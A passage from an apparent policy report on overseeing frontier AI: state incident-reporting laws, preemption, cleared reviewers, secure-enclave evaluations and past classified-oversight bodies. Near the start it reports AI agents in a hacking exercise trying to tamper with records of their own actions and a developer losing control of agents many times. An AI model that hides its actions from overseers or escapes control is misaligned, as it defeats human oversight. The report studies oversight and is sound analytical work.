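The attack on Hugging Face was a much harder test of the act. State officials said it didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attack caused no known deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, which ruled out three of the four kinds of incident. The fourth, deception of the developer, arguably applied. METR found that many of the agents were interested in tampering with records of their own actions, and OpenAI had designed the exercise to test hacking, not to provoke deception of OpenAI. The state would still have needed to show a materially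 higher catastrophic risk.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho's outlet that California should have adopted his broader 2024 bill, which Newsom vetoed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

California then turned to older legal powers. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena around the start of October. He sued on November 16. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The unfair competition law does, however, let a plaintiff rely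 on violations of other statutes.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but they suggest that state officials learned the scale of the problem by demanding records, after the act's incident rules had failed to bring in a report on the best-known case. The complaint blames OpenAI for the missing information, and the passage that describes the company "stonewalling" does not mention the Pentagon.

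*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that Newsom had already begun to look for stronger tools, directing agencies on September 18 to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Two new laws also deal with audits, but neither requires a developer to accept one. According to Moses, SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a mandatory register for people who audit AI from 2029.

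*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the act, argues that California must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Lowering the reporting threshold would probably help more than narrowing the national security clause, at least for commercial models. For the defense model in the example, the contract clause would also need to be addressed.

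### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stronger bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It would also have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division ask for a developer's full safety protocol, with only the redactions that federal law required. A company couldn't have withheld a passage from those officials just by citing its own view of national security, as it can under SB 53.

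Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's. New York still requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A defense contractor that had to wait ten business days for the Pentagon's permission would miss New York's deadline. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

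The European Union's AI Act separates military and civilian uses more clearly by exempting AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The act would not apply to a model supplied only to an American defense agency and never sold in Europe. A commercial model remains covered even if its developer also sells it to the Pentagon.

For such a model, European officials can see more than California's can. Developers who voluntarily sign the code of practice to show that they comply agree to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most powerful models by the time it goes on the market. They can redact only what national security laws require. Those include American secrecy laws, so a Secret finding about the water utilities would stay out of the report. But the developer couldn't black out a passage merely because it thought publication unwise,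 and it couldn't cite trade secrets, as it can in the documents it publishes under SB 53. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

### Federal supremacy and preemption

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Federal law overrides, or preempts, a state rule if Congress says so, if a company can't obey both, or if the rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do. States also can't regulate the federal government directly or single out the companies that deal with it.

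General reporting rules have a reasonable chance of surviving these tests. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld state rules that made out-of-state suppliers report and label liquor bound for military bases. SB 53 also requires reporting, and it applies to every large frontier developer, whoever its customers are. Courts are more likely to strike down a rule that lets a state control federal operations. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled against California's ban on private immigration detention because the ban would have given the state power over how the federal government held detainees. If California tried to block delivery of a military model until the developer published its transparency report, SB 53 would look more like the detention law.

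A closer precedent for secret work is the dispute over the NSA's collection of telephone records. In 2006, officials in several states tried to find out whether phone companies had helped the agency, and the federal government sued to stop them. A federal judge in San Francisco refused to shut the investigations down in 2007, but Congress ended them in 2008 with a law that forbids states to investigate a communication company's alleged help to an intelligence agency or to require disclosures about it. The law was aimed at phone and internet companies, but a developer that hosts customers' chats and files might argue that the law covers it too. If a court agreed, California could lose its power to ask about that developer's intelligence work, even without a new federal AI law.

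Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws more generally, and a proposed moratorium on them failed in 2025. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and Moses lists California's among its targets. The task force still has to find a legal ground. An executive order can't by itself repeal a state statute, and a voluntary federal framework gives developers few obligations that SB 53 would stop them from meeting.

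Companies can also challenge state AI laws in court, as xAI has done with California's AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data. xAI argues, among other things, that forced disclosure takes its trade secrets without compensation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that whether it does depends on how much detail the law demands, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have complied with quite general statements. By July 2026 the case had reached the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Open Markets Institute (2026). The same argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

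The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's June proposal to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, bar the states from adding their own rules and strengthen CAISI. Developers would then have one set of duties, and federal officials with clearances could read classified incident reports that OES can't. But enforcement would pass from a state attorney general to the federal government, which buys military AI. The Pentagon could be the customer for a model while another part of the same administration decided whether its developer had disclosed enough about it.

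## How cleared reviewers and secure access would work

Neither California's emergency office nor METR can read an incident report that federal officials have classified. Supporters of vetted reviewers want someone outside the developer to be able to read such reports, under rules that keep the details secret. Their proposals differ mainly in who controls the reviewer.

The table lists four arrangements, including developers' own cleared staff, whom companies sometimes present as a safeguard. A sealed system is a computer on which two sides can run a test together without seeing each other's material.

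| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | What the public may learn | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centers | The Defense Department | The Defense Department | The unreleased model and the classified benchmark | Only what officials release | The NSA director |
| Nuclear experts working with a developer | The Energy Department's nuclear agency | Each side pays its own staff | The model, which they judge using weapons secrets they already know | The design and accuracy of the resulting filter | The agency, on which facts it shares; the developer, on whether to use the filter |
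| Developers' cleared staff | The developer, from people the government clears | The developer | Some of the classified use | Only what the Pentagon and the developer release | Their managers and the Pentagon |
| Sealed system | The developer and the evaluator, by agreement | Whichever side sets up the computer | Test results, never the weights | Whatever their agreement allows | Either side, by refusing to approve the test |

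### Research centers between developers and the NSA

The most detailed proposal is Mingyan (Iris) Liu's October memo for FAS, which also appeared separately as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It names four federally funded centers that already do classified computing work: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. A review would have five steps:

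1. The agencies that Executive Order 14409 put in charge write the classified benchmark, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns the review to a center under an existing agreement, and the developer gives the center access directly.
3. The center tests the model on isolated computers and keeps full logs and the exact versions of the code. Besides hacking ability, it might test whether the model's safeguards survive repeated attempts to get around them.
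4. The center sends its sponsor a classified report on its methods, its results and the model's limitations. For each standard, the report gives one of three verdicts: "exceeds threshold," "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold."
5. The NSA director reads the report and decides whether the model is a covered frontier model.

The NSA would no longer grade models on its own, because a center would do the technical work and leave a written record. If the director cleared a model that the center had found over the threshold, an inspector general or a cleared congressional aide could later ask why. The "undetermined" verdict is also useful, because testers can give it when a model's abilities exceed what their test can measure, as happened when METR tested Claude Mythos 5.

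However, the center couldn't change the benchmark it was given. If the benchmark left out an important kind of attack, the center could say so in its report but would still have to score the model on that benchmark.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, with a smaller pilot year if the money isn't available. It expects 15–30 reviews a year at first, which would take 38–58 staff-years of technical work. Congress limits the Pentagon to 6,053 such staff-years across all its centers, so the program would use less than 1% of the total. FAS admits these are rough guesses, but based on them, cost looks like a minor obstacle. Time may be a bigger obstacle, since the center would have to fit its work into the existing 30 days.

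### Are the centers independent of the Pentagon?

FAS makes a good case that the centers are independent of developers. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they can't come to rely on an AI company's money.

The same agreements make the centers dependent on the government. The Defense Department would assign the reviews, pay for them and receive the reports. The NSA is part of that department and sponsors the IDA center. Centers must "fully disclose their activities" to their sponsors. A center that reported a serious mistake in the NSA's benchmark would be criticizing part of the department that decides whether to renew its agreement.

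The Pentagon also has a stake in the results. It runs several companies' models on classified networks and might not welcome a finding that one of them is dangerous. It has also been in a legal fight with Anthropic, which could suspect that any bad result for its models was retaliation.

FAS accepts that the centers are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that the conflict is smaller when someone outside the deciding office produces the evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has complained about noncompetitive contracts, weak oversight and centers that take on work outside their missions. FAS treats these as problems of governance and cost that do little to reduce the centers' technical skill. That is probably right, but weak oversight and noncompetitive contracts would also let a sponsor quietly pressure a reviewer. The centers could catch an honest technical error, which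 the NSA would presumably want to know about, but they are less well placed to judge a model when the Pentagon has a stake in the result.

A different sponsor would help. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a separate proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), would have the Commerce Department sponsor a new research center. Commerce isn't neutral either, since it issued the June directive that took Anthropic's models off the market, but it doesn't run the benchmark or command troops who use the models. For the main proposal, FAS rejects CAISI as the assessor because CAISI's budget is too small for it to complete so many reviews in 30 days.

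Officials could also publish how many models the centers reviewed each year and how often the NSA director departed from their findings. The public could then see whether the reviewers had any influence, without learning any of the test questions.

Private evaluators have the opposite problem, because developers choose them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund them.

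### Public criteria for trusted partners

FAS's second recommendation needs no cleared reviewers at all. NIST, advised by the NSA and CISA, would take public comments and then publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. An organization might have to:

- show that it has helped protect critical infrastructure and has a specific use for the model
- keep the model secure
- offer a security benefit in proportion to the commercial advantage it gains
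- log its use of the model and accept responsibility for it

Doing business with the developer wouldn't disqualify an applicant, but officials couldn't choose an applicant for that reason. Officials would recheck partners from time to time. FAS estimates a one-time cost of $2.5 million and less than $1 million a year to keep the criteria current.

FAS bases its warning on the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021 without clear public criteria for membership. Large cloud and security companies dominated the first group of members, and CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to explain how others could join.

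The criteria could work against some of the organizations that most need help. A rural water utility could use a model that finds flaws in pump controllers, but it probably couldn't show that it can protect the model from theft. NIST might have to let a security company run the model on the utility's behalf. FAS also wanted the criteria in place before officials chose any partners, but by October officials had been sending partner lists to AI labs for more than three months.

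### A nuclear filter built with classified knowledge

The research centers would send their findings up a classified chain. Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, is the best example of classified knowledge improving a public product.

The partnership began in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment for answers that could help someone build a weapon. They then wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company's team. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

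The NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to hand over users' chats, so they tested the filter on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the filter had labeled each prompt correctly, Anthropic adjusted the filter, and they repeated the process. The filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right.

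Those figures are less impressive than they look. For all three to be true, dangerous prompts must have made up nearly three quarters of the test, so only about 80 of the roughly 300 prompts were harmless. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 in 100 harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Dangerous conversations are rare in real use. If they were 1 in 10,000 of all nuclear conversations, that error rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case.

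Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the filter on a portion of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the filter flagged people who were only discussing events. A second step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The filter also caught members of Anthropic's testing team who didn't know it was running.

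Outsiders still can't measure how much the filter misses without knowing which answers are dangerous. The NNSA's experts know, but secrecy rules largely prevent them from discussing it in public. Outsiders therefore have to trust the agency's judgment, though they get a working safeguard and some figures they can debate. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

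Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the filter as building on more than a year of joint work with the government on using Claude safely in top secret settings. But the government can end this kind of cooperation for unrelated reasons. After President Trump told agencies in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company, as Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

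The method is also easier to apply to nuclear weapons than to hacking. The physics of a bomb changes slowly, so a list of indicators stays useful for years, while hackers find new software flaws every week.

### Developers' cleared staff

Developers can also assign their own cleared staff to classified work. OpenAI announced in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its cleared engineers would help the government use its models on classified networks, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop." The models run only in the cloud, with safety filters that OpenAI controls and can update. OpenAI said this setup lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon keeps to limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

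These employees could notice problems that nobody else would see. They know the model well, and the classified logs may show how it behaves with real military users. An outside reviewer given the same logs for a week might understand much less.

But OpenAI's staff are independent only of the Pentagon, not of OpenAI, which pays them, decides what they work on and earns money from the contract they watch over. If they find that a safeguard has failed, OpenAI has the same reasons to keep quiet as it would with a commercial product, and it can use classification as an excuse. The announcement also doesn't define "in the loop", so it's unclear whether the researchers read individual requests or can stop a use they think is dangerous. The contract might cover this, but the government blacked out the section on oversight.

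OpenAI's stated remedy if the government broke the terms would be to end the contract. Doing so over a single incident would be drastic, and the company might not be able to tell the public why it did it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also gives any developer reason to hesitate before starting such a dispute.

Cleared staff are still worth having, and they could be more useful to outsiders if the contract let them report safety failures to an inspector general or a cleared outside reviewer without asking a manager first.

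### Testing inside a sealed system

For commercial models, a technical alternative called a secure enclave can reduce the need to trust either side. An enclave is a protected area of a computer chip. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can compare this with the fingerprint they expected and refuse to send data if they don't match. In theory, cheating would require the cloud company and the chip maker to work together.

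Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use such a system without seeing each other's secrets:

1. One side sets up the enclave and pays for it. In return it gets one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides check the signed fingerprint.
3. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads its questions and scoring code.
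4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its own, but software checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which can't send data out.
5. If both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they agreed should have them.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial with UK AISI and Anthropic that took less than two hours to run. The trial used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of biology questions, so neither side had much to protect.

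Both sides in the 2026 test had real secrets to protect. Google DeepMind announced it that August, in *Building trust in proprietary model benchmarks using cryptographically secure environments* (2026), as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety questions that no model had processed before, and its staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second set of questions, about harmful content in Singapore.

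Google had more power in this test than the theory allows because it owned the model, supplied the cloud computers and ran the service that checked the fingerprints. AVERI also knowingly accepted that some of Google's code was too difficult to open for inspection. An evaluator could get a stronger guarantee by using a different company's cloud. The test also ran on only one graphics chip, while the largest models need many connected machines. Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was the staff time needed for legal agreements and code review.

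A reviewer who can only question a model and read its answers gets limited evidence. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes letting evaluators measure a model's internal computations inside the enclave. A standard interface would provide the measurements without exposing the weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much data could leave, since someone with enough measurements might reconstruct part of the model. The basic hardware is ready for use, according to the paper, but the interface was still an untested design.

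A related experiment suggests that secure enclaves could work on large models. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), whose company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave service, report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the think tank Pour Demain used UK AISI's measuring software in an enclave on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. The encryption slowed the work by about a third, mostly because the measuring software forces the model to run less efficiently. That slowdown is acceptable if the alternative is no access, but few evaluators have the option of using an enclave yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

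### When the finding itself is secret

A sealed enclave protects what each side puts in, but people still have to decide who may know the result. Suppose METR uses public manuals to write questions about water utilities, then runs them on an unreleased model in an enclave. Officials normally can't classify findings that METR produces independently, so the enclave only has to protect the developer's trade secrets and METR's questions.

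If CAISI runs a set of questions classified Secret instead, the enclave helps much less. It would have to be in a facility approved for Secret material, and someone with a clearance would have to read the model's answers to judge whether an attack would work. CAISI could program the enclave to release only "pass" or "fail", but an official would still have to decide whether that result could leave the facility.

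Enclaves could still reassure developers that the NSA gives every company the same test. If the agency published a fingerprint of the benchmark in advance, each enclave could later prove that it had run that version. Nobody could work out the questions from the fingerprint, and the NSA couldn't quietly make the test harder for a company it disliked. This wouldn't show whether the test was any good, so cleared reviewers would still have to read it.

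### What a clearance costs

The first drawback is the time it takes to clear a reviewer. In the latest figures that ClearanceJobs reported for contractors, an initial Top Secret clearance takes an average of 243 days and a Secret one 197. A reviewer who applied for Top Secret on the day a developer submitted its model would, on average, get an answer about seven months after the NSA's 30 days ended.

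Official reports can make the process look much faster. The figures in the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret, cover only the background investigation, and only the fastest 90% of cases. The decision that follows now takes longer than the investigation, accounting for 126 of the 243 days for Top Secret. GAO has also noted that several intelligence organizations recorded their processing times inaccurately, so all these numbers warrant some caution.

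The clearance agency told reporters in June that AI was cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). That may eventually shorten the wait, but ClearanceJobs found that total clearance times for contractors were still rising. Government agencies face the same delay. In September, CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

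Any fast review therefore has to rely on people who already hold clearances. Most work for the government or its contractors, or used to. They may know a lot about hacking, but fewer have studied how a model might deceive its testers.

Citizenship narrows the choice of reviewers further because, with rare exceptions, only US citizens can get a clearance. An agency may give a foreign expert limited access for a particular project, but only to information that the US government would be willing to share with the expert's government. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, and some of the most experienced evaluators work abroad, including those at UK AISI and Apollo Research in London. A researcher from China would have almost no chance of seeing the classified results, even if they were the best person in the United States to examine the model.

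A reviewer also accepts lifelong restrictions on what she can publish. The duty to protect classified information has no end date at any level. For the most sensitive intelligence material, she must also sign an agreement to let officials check, before publication, anything she later writes that draws on that material or describes related activities. The government can enforce such agreements even if no secret gets out. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government didn't claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits.

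An evaluator who attends one classified briefing on models' hacking ability could spend years having to submit papers to an agency for review, including papers about public models. An organization such as METR could limit this burden by clearing two or three people and keeping everyone else out of the briefings. The others could still publish freely, but their cleared colleagues couldn't tell them what to look for.

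The government can also take a clearance away. A person who loses one can usually appeal within the agency, but courts rarely question the decision. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, pending a review. A cleared reviewer who criticizes a federal test therefore puts her colleagues' access at risk as well as her own, and the government can revoke everyone's access without showing that her criticism was wrong.

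## How cleared oversight has worked in other fields

Government control over clearances doesn't necessarily stop cleared reviewers from doing their job. Two American bodies have checked nuclear weapons work, a third checked surveillance, and a British one checked telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. All four had access to information the public couldn't see, and each told the public something unwelcome. Two of them have since lost most of their members.

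### The Drell panel on nuclear warheads

In the spring of 1990, the public learned that the US nuclear weapons laboratories wanted the SRAM-A, a short-range missile, kept off bombers standing ready on the runway. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990), Energy Department officials told a Senate committee that all the weapons were now safe, but the directors of the three national laboratories cast doubt on that claim in their testimony.

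The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists for a second opinion. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel. John Foster had run the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. They had no special legal right to documents, so they relied on their clearances, their long experience as government advisers, and the committee, which helps decide each year what the Pentagon and the laboratories may spend.

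The panel's most detailed warning concerned the W88, a warhead on the navy's new Trident II missile. Its designers had used a conventional explosive that is more likely than newer types to go off in a crash or fire. They had also arranged the warheads around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. The panel worried that an accident while crews were loading a missile could set off the propellant and then the warheads. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) said such accidents could release dangerous amounts of plutonium into the environment, or even cause a nuclear explosion.

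The committee published the panel's unclassified report that December as *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), and anyone could buy a copy from the Government Printing Office. The report explained which weapons worried the panel and why, without revealing how to build or sabotage one.

The report's effect is harder to judge. The air force had already taken the SRAM-A off alert before the report appeared. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a later assessment by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, finds that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, largely because the government had retired the weapons. The end of the Cold War would have led to many of those retirements anyway. The navy kept the W88 and never gave it the less sensitive explosive. The panel could warn Congress about a danger, but it disbanded long before anyone could ask it whether the navy's reasons for that decision were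 good enough.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) recounts that during the Cold War, the government shielded the plants that make and dismantle nuclear weapons from independent oversight to maximize production, and workers, neighbors and the environment suffered serious harm. In 1988, after a series of revelations about unsafe plants, Congress created a permanent oversight body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, with five seats for experts whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

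The law requires the energy secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information that the board considers necessary. The secretary may deny a person access only if they lack the right clearance or don't need the access for their duties. The board therefore decides what its work requires, whereas for most classified information the agency decides who has a need to know.

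The board can't order the department to do anything. It makes public recommendations, which the department must answer publicly but may reject. When the department rejected a 2019 recommendation about tritium facilities in South Carolina, the board went on demanding yearly reports on what managers were doing to protect workers there. The board must also tell Congress every six months which of its information requests the secretary has denied.

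In October 2025 the board finished an investigation at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. Employees had complained about quality checks on components that keep the explosives safe while staff handle them. No one without a clearance could have inspected those components. The board identified 19 ways to improve safety and published a version of its report.

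#### The 2018 order

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which narrowed the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access. It defined "public health and safety" as the health of people outside a site's boundary, which left out the workers most exposed to an accident. The order also excluded lower-hazard facilities. According to ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication, department staff could talk to the board only after headquarters had told them what to say.

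The board's Republican and Democratic members unanimously objected to the order. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2018) told the department that the law let the board, not the department, determine what it needed to oversee. The Energy Communities Alliance's *Bipartisan DNFSB calls on DOE, Congress for additional hearings and collaboration* (2018) reported that the members wrote to the congressional committees that controlled the department's budget and announced more public meetings on the order.

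Congress sided with the board in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, which limited the secretary's grounds for refusing access and made clear that the board could see drafts and internal advice, though it couldn't publish them. *Nuclear Safety* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the order had been inconsistent even with the older law. The department revised the order, and in 2022 it and the board signed an agreement on access. In July 2025, the board (2025) told Congress that it had no denials to report for the previous six months.

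#### The 2026 denials

Cooperation broke down within months, although the law hadn't changed. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress in January that its staff had spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada with the NNSA, the agency that helped Anthropic build its nuclear filter. Meanwhile, the NNSA's leaders conditionally approved an exemption from fire-safety rules, even though the agency's own experts had concluded that an exemption wasn't technically justifiable.

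On March 10, two senior department officials told field offices to check with headquarters before answering any request from the board that might exceed its authority. They had an argument for doing so, since the board is advisory, its authority covers only defense nuclear facilities, and the law excludes "the safety of atomic weapons" from its functions. They also wanted to protect the president's and the secretary's internal deliberations.

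In its April 2026 letter to the energy secretary, the board pointed out that the next sentence of the law entitles it to any weapons information its work requires. The memo also barred officials from sharing draft standards, which is hard to reconcile with Congress's 2020 amendment.

The day after the memo, the NNSA paused its help with a review at Pantex. The board's staff had asked for 33 documents on the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, because a faulty tester could send stray current into a weapon. By July the staff still hadn't been able to do the review. In its July report to Congress (2026), the board listed eight explicit denials and called its access problems "the most significant in its history."

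The board also had only one member left, Patricia Lee. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaign article from nuclear-news, blames administrations of both parties for failing to fill the seats. Without a quorum the board can't issue formal recommendations, and some department officials argued that the lack of a quorum also excused them from answering its requests. The board replied that the department's duty to cooperate doesn't depend on a quorum. It also cited existing delegations of some of the chair's powers, and of some board functions to its staff, which help explain why it kept issuing letters and reports to Congress.

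That summer the board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports and other technical documents while it worked with the department on a "document sensitivity review," according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. At least some findings were reaching the press again by October, when ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026) quoted a September staff report about a nuclear waste site in New Mexico. But the department had gained some influence over what its overseer published, without a court or act of Congress granting it.

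In August the department announced that it had revised 46 of its operating directives. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted a letter asking the department's acting inspector general to find out whether the changes weakened safety protections and who was involved in them. Three days later, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site* that the board still lacked full access there.

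### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

The safety board oversees a government department, so Britain's arrangement with Huawei is a better precedent for overseeing a private AI developer. In 2010 the company and the government agreed to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), where engineers with British security clearances examined the source code of equipment that Huawei sold to British phone networks. Huawei indirectly owns the centre (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2021).

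The main protection for the centre's independence from Huawei was its oversight board, which began work in 2014 under a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. Huawei executives sat on the board alongside officials and people from the phone companies. The accountants Ernst & Young regularly audited whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. According to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, the audit covered in the 2020 report found no major concern.

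The HCSEC Oversight Board's conclusions changed as the engineers learned more. In its 2016 annual report, the board told the National Security Adviser that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated any risks. By 2018 it could offer "only limited assurance".

One reason was that the engineers couldn't confirm that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software didn't reliably give the same result twice. In one product they later found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, some of them years out of date. A flaw in one version might therefore need fixing in dozens of places. This was sloppy engineering, and Li and Soo of the South China Morning Post reported that the oversight board's 2019 report ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects.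 That finding suggests the board wasn't looking for an excuse to ban Huawei.

Huawei didn't cut off access. It promised a five-year, $2 billion improvement program, but the overseers doubted it would work, according to TechRadar's *UK security experts criticise Huawei practices again*. According to Converge Digest's summary, the 2020 report disclosed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, and the board had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete the improvements.

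In July 2020 British ministers banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment and gave phone companies until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had. The immediate reason was new American sanctions, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips. The reviews didn't cause the ban, but by then ministers, phone companies and the public had been able to read about the defects for two years.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

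The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews American counterterrorism programs. At first, according to Lawfare, its members served at the president's pleasure and the White House controlled its work. In 2007 Congress made it an independent agency with a right to see relevant records, including classified ones. Members serve six-year terms and may stay up to a year after a term expires, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

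The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's best-known report came out in January 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting the telephone records of most Americans. The NSA's director had told Congress that surveillance programs had helped disrupt more than 50 plots. The board used its access to examine the cases in which officials said the phone records had helped. It found none involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the investigation's outcome. Three of the five members also concluded that the law the government cited did not adequately authorize the program.

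Six months later the board reported on Section 702, the law under which the NSA collects foreigners' communications from American companies. This time it found the program valuable and its core lawful, though it wanted stronger privacy safeguards. Intelligence agencies kept control over what was secret and agreed to declassify many facts for the report, but the board reached its own conclusions. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records.

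President Trump fired the board's three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without the quorum it needed to open investigations or issue reports as a board. Two of the three sued, and in May Judge Reggie Walton ruled that their removal was illegal. He wrote that if a president could fire members at will, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

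An appeals court suspended the ruling in July, so the firings stood (The Washington Times, 2025). *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025) reports that the court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) describes the *Slaughter* decision as ending protections against removal at independent agencies. In November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the appeals court to rule for the fired members.

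### The four bodies compared

| Body | Legal basis | Access | What the public got | What happened when the overseen body resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drell panel | A request from a congressional committee | Classified details of warheads | One unclassified report | The navy kept the W88; the panel had already disbanded |
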